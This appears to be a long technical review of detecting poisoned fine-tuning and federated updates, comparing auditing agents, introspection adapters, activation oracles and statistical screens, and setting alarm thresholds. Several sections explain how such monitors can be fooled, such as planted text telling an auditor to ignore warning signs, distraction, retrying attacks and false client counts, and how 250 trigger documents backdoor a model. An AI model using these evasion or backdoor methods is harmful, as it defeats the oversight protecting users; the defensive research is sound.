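Suppose four datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 5, and the two sets of values are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. The result, 100 and 0.8, points almost entirely towards the trait.

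A reviewer can then exaggerate the model's change in this direction and see which topics appear in its answers. In tests with animal preferences, the models began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, so it suits a laboratory that trains on another model's output better than a provider reviewing one customer's job.

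More ordinary-looking data can also carry hidden traits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested datasets of short answers to everyday requests that gave models a favourable view of a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A GPT-5.1-mini judge that knew the target and how the attack worked flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The low rate is partly because the researchers had already used the same model to remove suspicious examples, but the remaining examples still changed the models trained on them.

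Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interrogates another, gave the finished poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Asking the models four direct questions, including "What's your favourite thing?", worked better. A GPT-5 judge that read the answers flagged the poisoned models as having something wrong with them every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. When the favourable view depended on a trigger, the judge flagged one of the four poisoned models 80% of the time and the other three 0% to 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the clean model.

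## How a language model monitor can be misled

Every monitor can be misled because it gets some of its evidence from the party it is checking. A statistical screen receives only numbers from that party, but a language model can also receive arguments, and its own training may have taught it to overlook or invent things.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Monitors that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The customer | Auditing agents, data filters |
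| The changed model's answers | Whoever supplied the data or weights, indirectly | Auditing agents, introspection adapters |
| The changed model's activations | Whoever supplied the data or weights, indirectly | Activation oracles, autoencoders |
| Weights, losses and example counts | Each client | FedReason, statistical screens |
| Reference data, benchmarks and instructions | The defender | Most monitors |
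| The monitor's own training | The defender or an outside developer | Language model monitors, trained probes |

### Text from the attacker

Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try datasets that the auditing agent cannot understand and datasets that distract it. To distract the agent, an attacker might write in some training examples that the data are harmless and that the agent should ignore any sign to the contrary. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

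The customer can influence the agent through the training examples, the smaller model's summaries of them and the fine-tuned model's answers. An agent that would ignore a misleading instruction could still rely on a summary from a smaller model that followed the instruction. The customer can also distract the agent without stating anything false. The audits lasted around 20 turns, so an agent that spends most of them on a conspicuous but harmless oddity has few left to investigate the real attack.

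A client cannot use text to mislead the median, Krum or similar rules, because they take no text as input. *FedReason* gives a language model the same protection. The server writes every message to Claude, and clients can affect only the numbers in it. Apart from fixed instructions, the only free text is what Claude and its programs wrote earlier in the run.

Numbers can also mislead a monitor. Claude falsely accused two honest clients on the basis of accurate numbers, and clients can also report false ones. Each client reports how many examples it holds, and Claude's program against sign flipping used these counts as weights. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. If the smallest claims to hold 900, its weight in the average rises from 10% to 50%. Plain averaging has the same weakness, while the median, Krum and FLTrust ignore the counts. Neither attack in the FedReason experiments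 involved false counts.

### A changed model that reports on itself

An introspection adapter has the model under review describe its own behaviours, so the update being checked can affect the report. Shenoy and colleagues got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, even though the models had learned to deny their behaviours in chat. This is encouraging, but the models had not learned to resist the adapter. The adapters are public, so an attacker could in principle train a model to give innocent answers with one attached. The experiments did not test this attack.

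On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of the full adapter, which had rank 16 in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already contains the information in a form that is easy to put into words. It may also mean that a small change to the model could disrupt the report, though nobody has tested this.

Reports can also leave things out without any intent to deceive. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that their adapter never mentioned ciphers because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, and fine-tuning had trained the models only on producing the assistant's answers.

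The method of Kutsyk and Zieliński gives an attacker more influence, because it trains the reporter on the suspect model with that model's own fine-tuning data. A malicious customer who supplies the data therefore shapes the model too. Some reports predicted broad misalignment that was not obvious from the dataset, so the reporter did more than paraphrase the data. But this does not show that the reports would remain reliable if an attacker designed the dataset to influence the reporter.

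A different design might reduce the update's control over the report. In a standard introspection adapter, a layer with original weights W₀ and input x produces

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where Δh is the fine-tuning's contribution and BA is the introspection adapter. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, stop adding Δh directly and make it an input to the adapter instead:

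h = W₀x + B[A₁N(W₀x); A₂N(Δh)]

Here N normalises a vector, and the semicolon joins two vectors into one. The update can now affect the report only through what the adapter has learned to read from it. Yoshida and colleagues designed this version of the adapter to be more sensitive to changes, and it generally did better than the standard one. They did not test it against an attacker, so we don't know whether it also resists tampering.

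*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests a way to check a model's report without relying on its wording. In its experiments, models learned to make decisions for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Some of the models could then describe those preferences accurately, and in these models the internal components that produced the decisions overlapped more with those that produced the descriptions. A reviewer could look for the same overlap. But the preferences were simple linear functions, and an attacker might find a way to fake the overlap.

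*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recommends treating models' self-reports as supplementary evidence rather than as authoritative, which seems right for now. It also warns that techniques for improving introspection could make false reports more convincing.

### What a verbaliser learns to leave out

An activation oracle is separate from the model under review, so an update cannot rewrite it. But the oracle's own training can create blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the guessing game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on the activations of different models and asked each oracle for the secret word. These are the results for models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the game:

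| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the same kind of model it was reading did worse than the other oracles. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller on these models.

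The oracle still had the information, since a simple classifier could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. Each oracle had plausibly learned to treat its training model's secret word as background, because the word was always present during training but was rarely the answer.

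Shenoy and colleagues found a similar effect in introspection adapters. When they added one of two hidden behaviours to a model after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% of its answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When the base model already had the behaviour during the adapter's training, the rates were 8% and 10%.

If a poisoned update in a series gets through review and the provider then trains a new verbaliser on the changed model, that verbaliser may overlook the poisoned behaviour in every later version. It is safer to keep a verbaliser trained on an earlier, trusted version. The provider can also plant known behaviours in test copies to check that the verbaliser still reports them. The evidence on oracles comes from one model with 8 billion weights and five harmless words, so it is unknown how often oracles would miss a backdoor.

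Statistical screens that learn from past updates, such as FedLNS by Li and colleagues, can have the same fault. If attackers take part from the beginning, their updates help define what counts as normal, though the medians limit their influence while they are a minority.

### Plausible but false explanations

False descriptions can be as fluent as true ones. Lek and colleagues studied four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released. They had a language model split each description of an activation into claims and compare them with the text that had produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that another language model, seeing only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

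One source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but gave several conflicting names, all wrong. This can happen because the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth.

For someone reviewing an update, however, an unsupported claim may still be true. For example, when a model with a secret word reads neutral text that does not contain the word, a correct description of the secret would count as unsupported. Reviewers are looking for claims like this, but they can only tell whether one is true by testing the changed model's behaviour, not by comparing the claim with the text.

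Adding a second verbaliser does not easily solve this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an autoencoder's descriptions with an activation oracle's answers about the same activations and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. It also found that explanations can draw on the verbaliser's own processing rather than that of the model under study.

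Asking the verbaliser to state its confidence does not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles on secret words and found that their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The most reliable method was to have the oracle score each item on a list of possible answers, but a reviewer can rarely list every harm that an update might contain.

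A statistical screen produces a number, such as a cosine of −0.3, without an explanation that could be wrong. The number may mislead people about a client's intentions, but anyone who has the updates can check it.

### Client information and untrusted code

A language model monitor can also create privacy risks, regardless of its verdict. FedReason keeps the full weights on the server but sends statistics about each client to Claude's provider. Claude often inferred from these statistics what data the clients held. In one run, it correctly identified the only client with a particular class of images, which made up 4,944 of that client's 4,955 images. If the clients were hospitals and the classes were diagnoses, this would reveal the kind of information that federated learning is meant to protect. The server could already infer this information, but FedReason also exposes it to another company,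 and Claude's notes repeat it in later calls. The operator could add noise to the statistics or run an open-weight model on its own machines, but FedReason's developers have not evaluated either remedy.

Claude also writes programs that run on the server holding every client's model. The server permits only certain libraries, screens the code for forbidden operations, and blocks it from writing files or making network connections. *FedReason* acknowledges that restrictions inside Python are not a security boundary and recommends that the operating system isolate the code as well.

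The danger is greater when the same model reads an attacker's text and runs code, as Egler and colleagues' agent does. A customer who misled such an agent might get it to run harmful code as well as return a false verdict. The provider should therefore run the code where it cannot reach other customers' data or alter the audit records. Krum and the median avoid both risks because they run a few lines of fixed code on the operator's server.

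### Attackers who know the monitor

A fixed formula's main weakness is that an attacker may be able to compute its result before submitting an update. The probe in Tao and colleagues' Safe-FedLLM stays the same throughout training, so an attacker who obtained its parameters could check whether an update scored below 0.8. Krum is somewhat harder to predict because its scores depend on the other clients' updates, which an attacker has to estimate.

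An attacker can test an attack on the same language model that the monitor uses, although the model's verdicts vary from run to run. Draganov and colleagues did something similar when they filtered their poisoned datasets with the same model that later judged them. Egler and colleagues have published their auditing agent, which helps other researchers test it but also lets attackers practise against it.

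Variation in audit results can help an attacker who can try again. If an audit catches a certain attack 56% of the time and the results are independent, an attacker who submits it three times has an 82% chance of getting it through at least once. Banning customers after the first detection would reduce this risk, but it would also ban honest customers after false alarms.

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests against an attacker with full knowledge. Its system protects graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as research papers by their citations. A backdoor here is a small group of extra items and links that changes the classification of any item the attacker attaches it to.

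FedLSG has two stages:

1. On each client, fixed rules pick out suspicious links. A template turns statistics about each link into sentences, such as "This connection crosses community boundaries." A small model trained to imitate the server's language model scores these descriptions, and the classifier gives less influence to links that look suspicious.
2. On the server, another template describes each client's behaviour, including how far its weights differ from the shared model's. A language model gives the client a trust score, which the server combines with a score from fixed rules. The result sets the client's weight in the average to a value between 1 − κ and 1.

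Zhou and colleagues list an "aggregation-level trust influence" of 0.08, which appears to be κ. If so, a client with a trust score of zero keeps 92% of the weight of a fully trusted one. In the main tests, 12 of 20 clients were malicious, so even perfect trust scores would then have reduced the attackers' share of the average only from 60% to 58%.

FedLSG still cut the backdoor's success rate from 87–93% to 5–8% on three datasets, and from 95% to 30% on the largest, against an attack that makes its triggers resemble ordinary data. Most of this protection probably comes from the treatment of links rather than the trust scores, because in another test the success rate stayed low even when all 50 clients were malicious and there were no honest ones to receive higher scores.

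The size of the language model also made little difference. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the attack succeeded 8.2% of the time with a model of half a billion weights and 7.3% with one of 14 billion. Zhou and colleagues infer that semantic guidance matters more than model size. The language model may instead add little to the statistics in the sentences it reads, but Zhou and colleagues also report that the defence got worse when they removed the model's contribution from either stage.

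In the adaptive test, the attackers knew the language model, the classifier and the method for combining scores, and they optimised their triggers against the whole system. Their success rate rose only slightly, and it stayed below that of attackers who faced most of the other defences with no knowledge of them. This is better evidence than most language model monitors have, but the attackers could change only their own training data. They could not submit doctored model weights or misreport their trust, even though each client in the published algorithm calculates and uploads its own weight in the average.

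The attackers also could not write to the language model, because templates produced all the text. The test therefore provides little evidence about an auditor that reads a customer's own writing. The templates also turn many of the values into "low", "moderate" or "high", so a small change in a value often leaves the sentence the same. This gives gradient-based attacks little guidance, and an attacker using a different search method might have done better.

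### A test protocol

An operator should find out whether a monitor catches unfamiliar attacks, whether it withstands an attacker who has studied it, and whether a simpler method would do as well. The following tests address these questions:

1. Hold out whole types of attack. New examples of a familiar type are too easy, as Goel and colleagues' adapters showed when they did well on one kind of change and failed on another. Yoshida and colleagues tested their adapters on fine-tuned models and categories of harm that were both absent from training. An operator with eight types of attack could develop the monitor on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat this until it has held out each type once.

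2. Give the monitor to a red team. The team should have the instructions, the alarm threshold and a copy of any trained adapter, oracle or probe, along with a fixed number of attempts. It should try every input that a real attacker controls, including the data, the model's answers and any numbers that clients report. The operator should also measure how much harm the successful attacks can still do, since an attack that escapes detection by becoming harmless is not a failure of the monitor.

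3. Include many different honest updates. Egler and colleagues' 100 honest audits covered only five jobs, and repeated audits of one job say little about the next customer. If a monitor raises no alarm on five honest jobs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 59 jobs the limit is about 5%. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and this would be a good source of realistic controls.

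4. Check whether the honest updates are also safe. Yoshida and colleagues had a language model grade answers to 1,523 safety test prompts from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and compared each fine-tuned model's average with that of its base model. If the average for cybercrime rose from 1.4 to 2.1, for instance, the shift would be +0.7. The operator can then count justified warnings about honest customers' models separately from plain mistakes.

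5. Compare the monitor with a statistical method that uses the same data, as *FedReason* did with FLTrust. Someone with enough labelled fine-tunes to train an introspection adapter could use them to train a probe like Safe-FedLLM's. For fine-tuning audits, the baseline could be a simple classifier that uses the size of the weight difference and the change in benchmark scores. It is also worth replacing the language model with a much smaller one, as Zhou and colleagues did, to see whether its ability makes any difference.

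The operator should repeat the tests whenever the language model behind the monitor changes, because the old detection and false positive rates may no longer hold. An outside provider can alter or retire a model at any time.

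## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

Suppose a company runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of which are malicious, and audits each one with the agent that Egler and colleagues built. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks. It would flag about 6 of the malicious jobs and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones, so only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious.

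The share is this low because attacks are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, 36% of the alarms would be real, and if only one were, the share would be 0.6%. Axelsson described the same problem in 2000 for software that detects network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that people in the field still don't have a clear idea of how low false alarm rates need to be. In the example with 10 malicious jobs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800 honest jobs for half the alarms to be real.

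### Choosing a threshold

The agent's results at three false positive rates show what a looser threshold gains and costs:

| False positive rate | Malicious jobs flagged, of 10 | Honest jobs flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 500 |

Raising the false alarm rate from 0% to 1% catches five more attacks and adds 20 false alarms for each. Raising it from 1% to 5% adds about 1,000 false alarms for each additional attack caught. The company should accept the 1% rate if it would rather investigate 20 honest jobs than let one attack through, but few companies would accept a higher rate.

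*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit for classifiers that detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. It picks the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks 2. A fine-tuning company could similarly tolerate more alarms on jobs about dangerous subjects than on jobs that train customer-service chatbots.

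Weighting ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as misses is less lenient towards attackers than it sounds, because the weights apply to rates rather than counts. With 999 honest jobs for every malicious one, a missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. By that standard, the 1% rate is worth accepting and the 5% rate is not.

### How uncertain the 1% figure is

The 1% rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of honest jobs. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1% to 3%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small samples. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. At the low end of that range, about two-thirds of the company's alarms would be real, and at the high end only 1% would be.

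Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 100 audits as independent. Egler and colleagues audited five honest jobs 20 times each, and an innocent oddity that misleads one audit may mislead the next. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula by Kish to work out how many independent judgements k correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the audits' errors. If r were 0.3 for audits of the same job, 20 audits would be worth only three independent audits, and all 100 would be worth 15. Egler and colleagues don't report r. They also measured the detection and false positive rates on the same audits they used to set the threshold, which tends to make a monitor look better than it is.

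*Localize-and-Detect* shows that repeated audits can make the same error. Its method looks for phrases that recur in a fine-tuned model's answers but not in the original model's. In three runs on 30 clean models, it flagged only one model, the same one each time, because that model kept writing "make sure" when summarising dialogues. Counting this as three false alarms in 90 audits gives an interval of 0.7% to 9.4% for the false-alarm rate. It is more appropriate to count it as one false alarm in 30 models, which gives 0.1% to 17%.

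The false alarm rate also depends on who the customers are. The agent's one false alarm came from one of the five honest jobs, so the measured rate was 5% for that job and zero for the others. The agent also tended to give high scores to the job about proteins and diseases, which it treated as a source of false medical information. A company with many biomedical customers might therefore have a false alarm rate far above 1%.

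The company can estimate the false positive rate from its own customers' jobs without knowing which customers are malicious, because nearly every alarm is false if attacks are rare. Ten alarms in the first 1,000 jobs from different customers would put the rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

### Requiring two monitors to agree

Suppose the company also has a statistical screen that detects 80% of attacks and flags 5% of honest jobs, and the company acts only when both the screen and the agent flag a job. If their errors are independent, about 4.5 of the agent's 5.6 correct alarms (80%) and 5 of its 100 false alarms (5%) would remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

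If instead the screen also flags every honest job that the agent flags, all 100 false alarms remain, and the company catches one fewer attack than it would with the agent alone.

Cases in between follow from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two monitors have false positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both flag an honest job is

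p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If the agent has a false alarm rate of 1% and the other monitor has a rate of 5%, the probability that both flag the same clean update is 0.0005 + 0.0217ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their false alarms. This correlation can't exceed 0.44, because the two monitors can't share more false alarms than the agent raises.

| Rule | Correlation of false alarms | Malicious jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
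|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| Both must flag | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Both must flag | 0.1 | 4.5 | 27 | 14% |
| Both must flag | 0.2 | 4.5 | 48 | 8.5% |
| Both must flag | 0.44 | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Either may flag | 0 | 9.1 | 594 | 1.5% |

A correlation of just 0.1 between the two monitors' errors leaves more than five times as many false alarms as independent errors would. Whether a language model adds much to a statistical screen therefore depends on how much their errors overlap and on how accurate each one is.

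Overlap also affects detection. The table assumes that the agent and the screen detect attacks independently, but the number that both catch could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.6. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that two tests that tend to catch the same cases will together detect more than independent tests would if both must be positive, but fewer if either is enough. It adds that studies of each test alone don't reveal the overlap.

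### Whether monitors share their errors

No published study appears to have run a statistical screen and a language model monitor on the same honest updates and counted the false alarms they share. *FedReason* comes close, but it scores each method separately. One of its runs, which had no attackers, suggests how shared errors could arise. Claude's program cut a client's weight to a fifth if its update repeatedly pointed away from the average of the others. The rule penalised one client in 11 rounds because nearly all its images belonged to one class. At round 21 Claude described this client as honest but kept the rule. A fixed cosine screen would probably have penalised the same client.

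Studies of language models in other tasks mostly find that their errors overlap substantially. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors.

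Using a model from another company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' activations to recognise true statements. Errors were less correlated between classifiers from different model families than between classifiers from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both classifiers in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

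*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a task closer to security monitoring, in which language models read computer logs to find signs of an attack. The models produced 37 different false alarms, and only one came from more than one model. Perhaps there are more ways to be wrong when flagging a specific entry in a long log than when making a yes-or-no judgement.

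Combining a numerical monitor with a language model also looks promising. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that activation classifiers and language models that read the text often did better together than either did alone, which suggests that they make different errors. However, the combination did not beat the strongest language model, and the study classified conversations rather than training updates.

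*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested the "both must flag" rule with an activation-based monitor and a handwritten sentence parser. The rule eliminated false alarms, but the parser raised none on its own, so the result provides little evidence about how often monitors' false alarms overlap.

Monitors of training updates will probably share some false alarms, because an honest job can be unusual in several ways at once. For example, training on Kashmiri text may change the weights in an uncommon direction and also weaken refusals, so a screen and an agent could both raise an alarm. Two agents that read the same dataset would probably share more false alarms. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which concerns diagnostic tests for animals, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to be wrong on the same cases more often. A company should therefore choose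 a second monitor that uses different evidence, such as weight differences if the first monitor reads the training data.

The company can check the overlap by running the screen on 20 honest jobs that the agent has flagged. If the errors are independent, the screen should flag about one of them (5%). If it flags most of them, requiring both monitors to agree will prevent few false alarms. If the agent's false positive rate is 1%, collecting 20 such jobs takes about 2,000 audits.

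### Which check to run first

If both monitors must flag a job, the order in which they run doesn't change the final verdicts. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about COVID-19 tests, where the order affects only cost and waiting time. In the 10,000-job example, running the screen before the agent reduces the number of audits from 10,000 to about 508. Each audit costs about $1 with a basic set of tools.

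However, the screen clears two of the ten malicious jobs, so the agent never examines them. These are likely to be the attacks with ordinary-looking weight changes, for which a language model is most needed. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulation, giving the laboratory test only to people with a positive rapid test cut the number of laboratory tests from 100,000 to 3,034 when infections were rare. It also cut the share of infections detected from 90% to 63%.

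A looser threshold for the screen reduces this problem, because its false alarms lead only to an audit. If the screen caught 95% of attacks and flagged 30% of honest jobs, the agent would audit about 3,000 jobs. If their errors were independent, both monitors would flag 5.3 malicious jobs and 30 honest ones. That is nearly as many attacks as the agent catches alone, with less than a third of the audits and false alarms.

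The company could instead audit the jobs that the screen clears and flag a job if either monitor raises an alarm. This catches about nine of the ten attacks but requires almost 9,500 audits and flags about 600 honest jobs. A compromise is to give the screen two thresholds, so that it clears jobs with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to the language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that combining a classifier that needs little compute with a language model in this way produced fewer errors than some language models alone, although the uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped.

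Skipping the faster screening step can increase false alarms as well as computation. *Localize-and-Detect* first compares token probabilities to choose three suspicious tasks out of 141, then searches the model's answers on those tasks for planted content. With the shortlist, the method missed 8 of the 64 attacks that the search could detect when given the right task. But searching all 141 tasks took about 31 times as much GPU time and flagged 21 of 30 clean models, compared with one of 30 with the shortlist. If errors were independent across tasks, a false alarm rate of only 0.85% per task would flag 70% of clean models.

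### Responding to an alarm

An alarm that has a 5% chance of being right is a reason to investigate, not to ban a customer. Banning everyone the agent flagged would remove about 18 honest customers for each attacker. The company can match its response to the strength of the evidence:

- **Hold the update.** Egler and colleagues' agent runs before deployment, so holding a flagged job costs an honest customer some time and keeps a malicious model out of use. This is a reasonable response to any alarm. A federated server can't easily pause a round, but it can leave out the suspected client or reduce its weight.
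- **Audit it again.** Giving all 106 flagged jobs ten more audits and a review would cost about $1,200 with the basic tools. Repetition helps if the alarm was a fluke, but not if every audit misreads the same feature of the job. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, ten audits would be worth 2.2, and no number of audits would be worth more than 2.6. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive medical result with a different kind of test. Here, the most convincing test is to try the suspected trigger or cipher on both versions of the model.
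- **Retrain without the suspect data.** This makes sense when the investigation finds a few bad examples in a useful dataset. Retraining costs about as much as the original job, and the new model needs its own audit in case some of the poison remains. In subliminal learning, no particular examples stand out as harmful, so the company would have to reject the whole dataset.
- **Roll back.** If the update is already in use, the operator has to restore an earlier version. With a LoRA adapter this only means removing the adapter. In federated learning, subtracting the bad update isn't enough, because other clients have since trained on the weights it altered. The server has to return to a copy saved before the attack and repeat the later rounds.

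How far back those copies must go depends on how long detection takes. In one FedReason run, Claude did not permanently exclude the label flippers until round 21. They had taken part from the start, so a full rollback would have required restarting training.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. FedReason's server falls back on plain averaging, which gives no protection against sign flipping. If attacks are a serious concern, using the median or leaving the model unchanged for that round would be safer.

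## Screening updates in frontier training pipelines

In a frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time, the laboratory's own machines compute every gradient, so an outsider can't submit a doctored update. Poison has to come through the training data, the reward signals that score the model's answers in later stages, or an insider who can change the code or the weights.

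Rules such as Krum and the median are of little use here because they need independent clients, most of them honest. The laboratory's machines all run the same code on random shares of the same data. If an insider alters that code, every machine computes a gradient that is wrong in the same way, so none stands out.

### How little poison a large run needs

Research on poisoned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. At the 0.1% figure from earlier work, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough.

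Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. 100 documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. This included the largest model, even though it saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

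The same pattern held for a backdoor that switches output from English to German, which the researchers added to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights. It also held in fine-tuning, when they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean data had little effect on the attack.

It is unclear how far this extends. The largest of these models is small by frontier standards, and writing gibberish is probably easier to learn than subtle sabotage. Further clean training also weakened the German backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Frontier models are trained extensively after pretraining, so some backdoors may not survive to release.

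### What the gradients would show

If each training step averages the gradients of 2,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model would train for about 63,000 steps. The 250 documents would affect at most 250 of those steps, and in a typical affected step, one sequence in 2,000 would contain poison.

Let σ be the spread of individual sequences' gradients in some direction. The average of n sequences varies by about σ/√n from step to step. A poisoned sequence that deviates from the norm by D shifts the average by D/n, so to shift it by one standard deviation of its normal variation, the sequence needs

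D = σ√n

With n = 2,000, that is about 45σ. Even an outlier that extreme would leave the batch's gradient looking ordinary, and larger batches can hide larger outliers. An attacker also has no reason to concentrate the poison in a few batches. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

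Statistics on individual sequences are more promising, and training already computes a loss for each one. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 has an expected loss of at least ln 200,000, or about 12.2, which is several times the loss on ordinary text. The gibberish documents should stand out in a log of losses, along with corrupted files and other harmless junk. A document that switches into fluent German probably would not stand out, so finding it requires a reader who notices that the switch makes no sense.

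### Runs that accept work from strangers

Some projects do accept outside gradients, because they train language models over the internet on computers that belong to volunteers or paid participants. When the model is too large for any one computer, they use pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds only a few layers. A worker receives activations from the stage before it and passes its own to the next, and gradients return along the same route. A malicious worker can corrupt either signal, and the corruption spreads to every stage the signal reaches afterward.

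Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place a trusted computer called a verifier between consecutive stages. It keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) h̄_t

Here h̄_t is the average activation from the workers at that stage in step t, and β is 0.9. The verifier measures each worker's distance from the running average in four ways, one of which is the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a worker if any distance x satisfies

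|x − median| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

where q₁ and q₃ are the quartiles of recent acceptable distances. If those quartiles are 0.8 and 1.2, the median is 1.0 and k is 1.5, the verifier flags distances above 1.6 or below 0.4. It adjusts k to hold false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 1%. Five violations normally lead to a ban, and a worker can clear a violation with 100 clean steps. A similar test covers gradients.

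In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million weights for 5,000 steps. The first 1,000 steps used only honest workers. After that, a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82:

| Attack | Detection rate | Final loss, no defence | Final loss, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
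| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Noise added to activations | 91.7% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients replaced with random values | 100% | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 75–79% | 4.17–4.22 | 3.94–3.97 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs flipped in 1–30% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.93–3.99 | 3.94–3.99 |

SENTINEL reliably stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Judging by the reported figures, it banned at most 4 of about 104 honest workers in any of these runs. When 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, it caught 87% to 92% of them and banned roughly 3% to 9% of the honest workers. Results varied more on larger models. It caught 69% of attackers in a run with 4 billion weights, and in one test with 1.2 billion weights, almost two-thirds of the workers it banned were honest.

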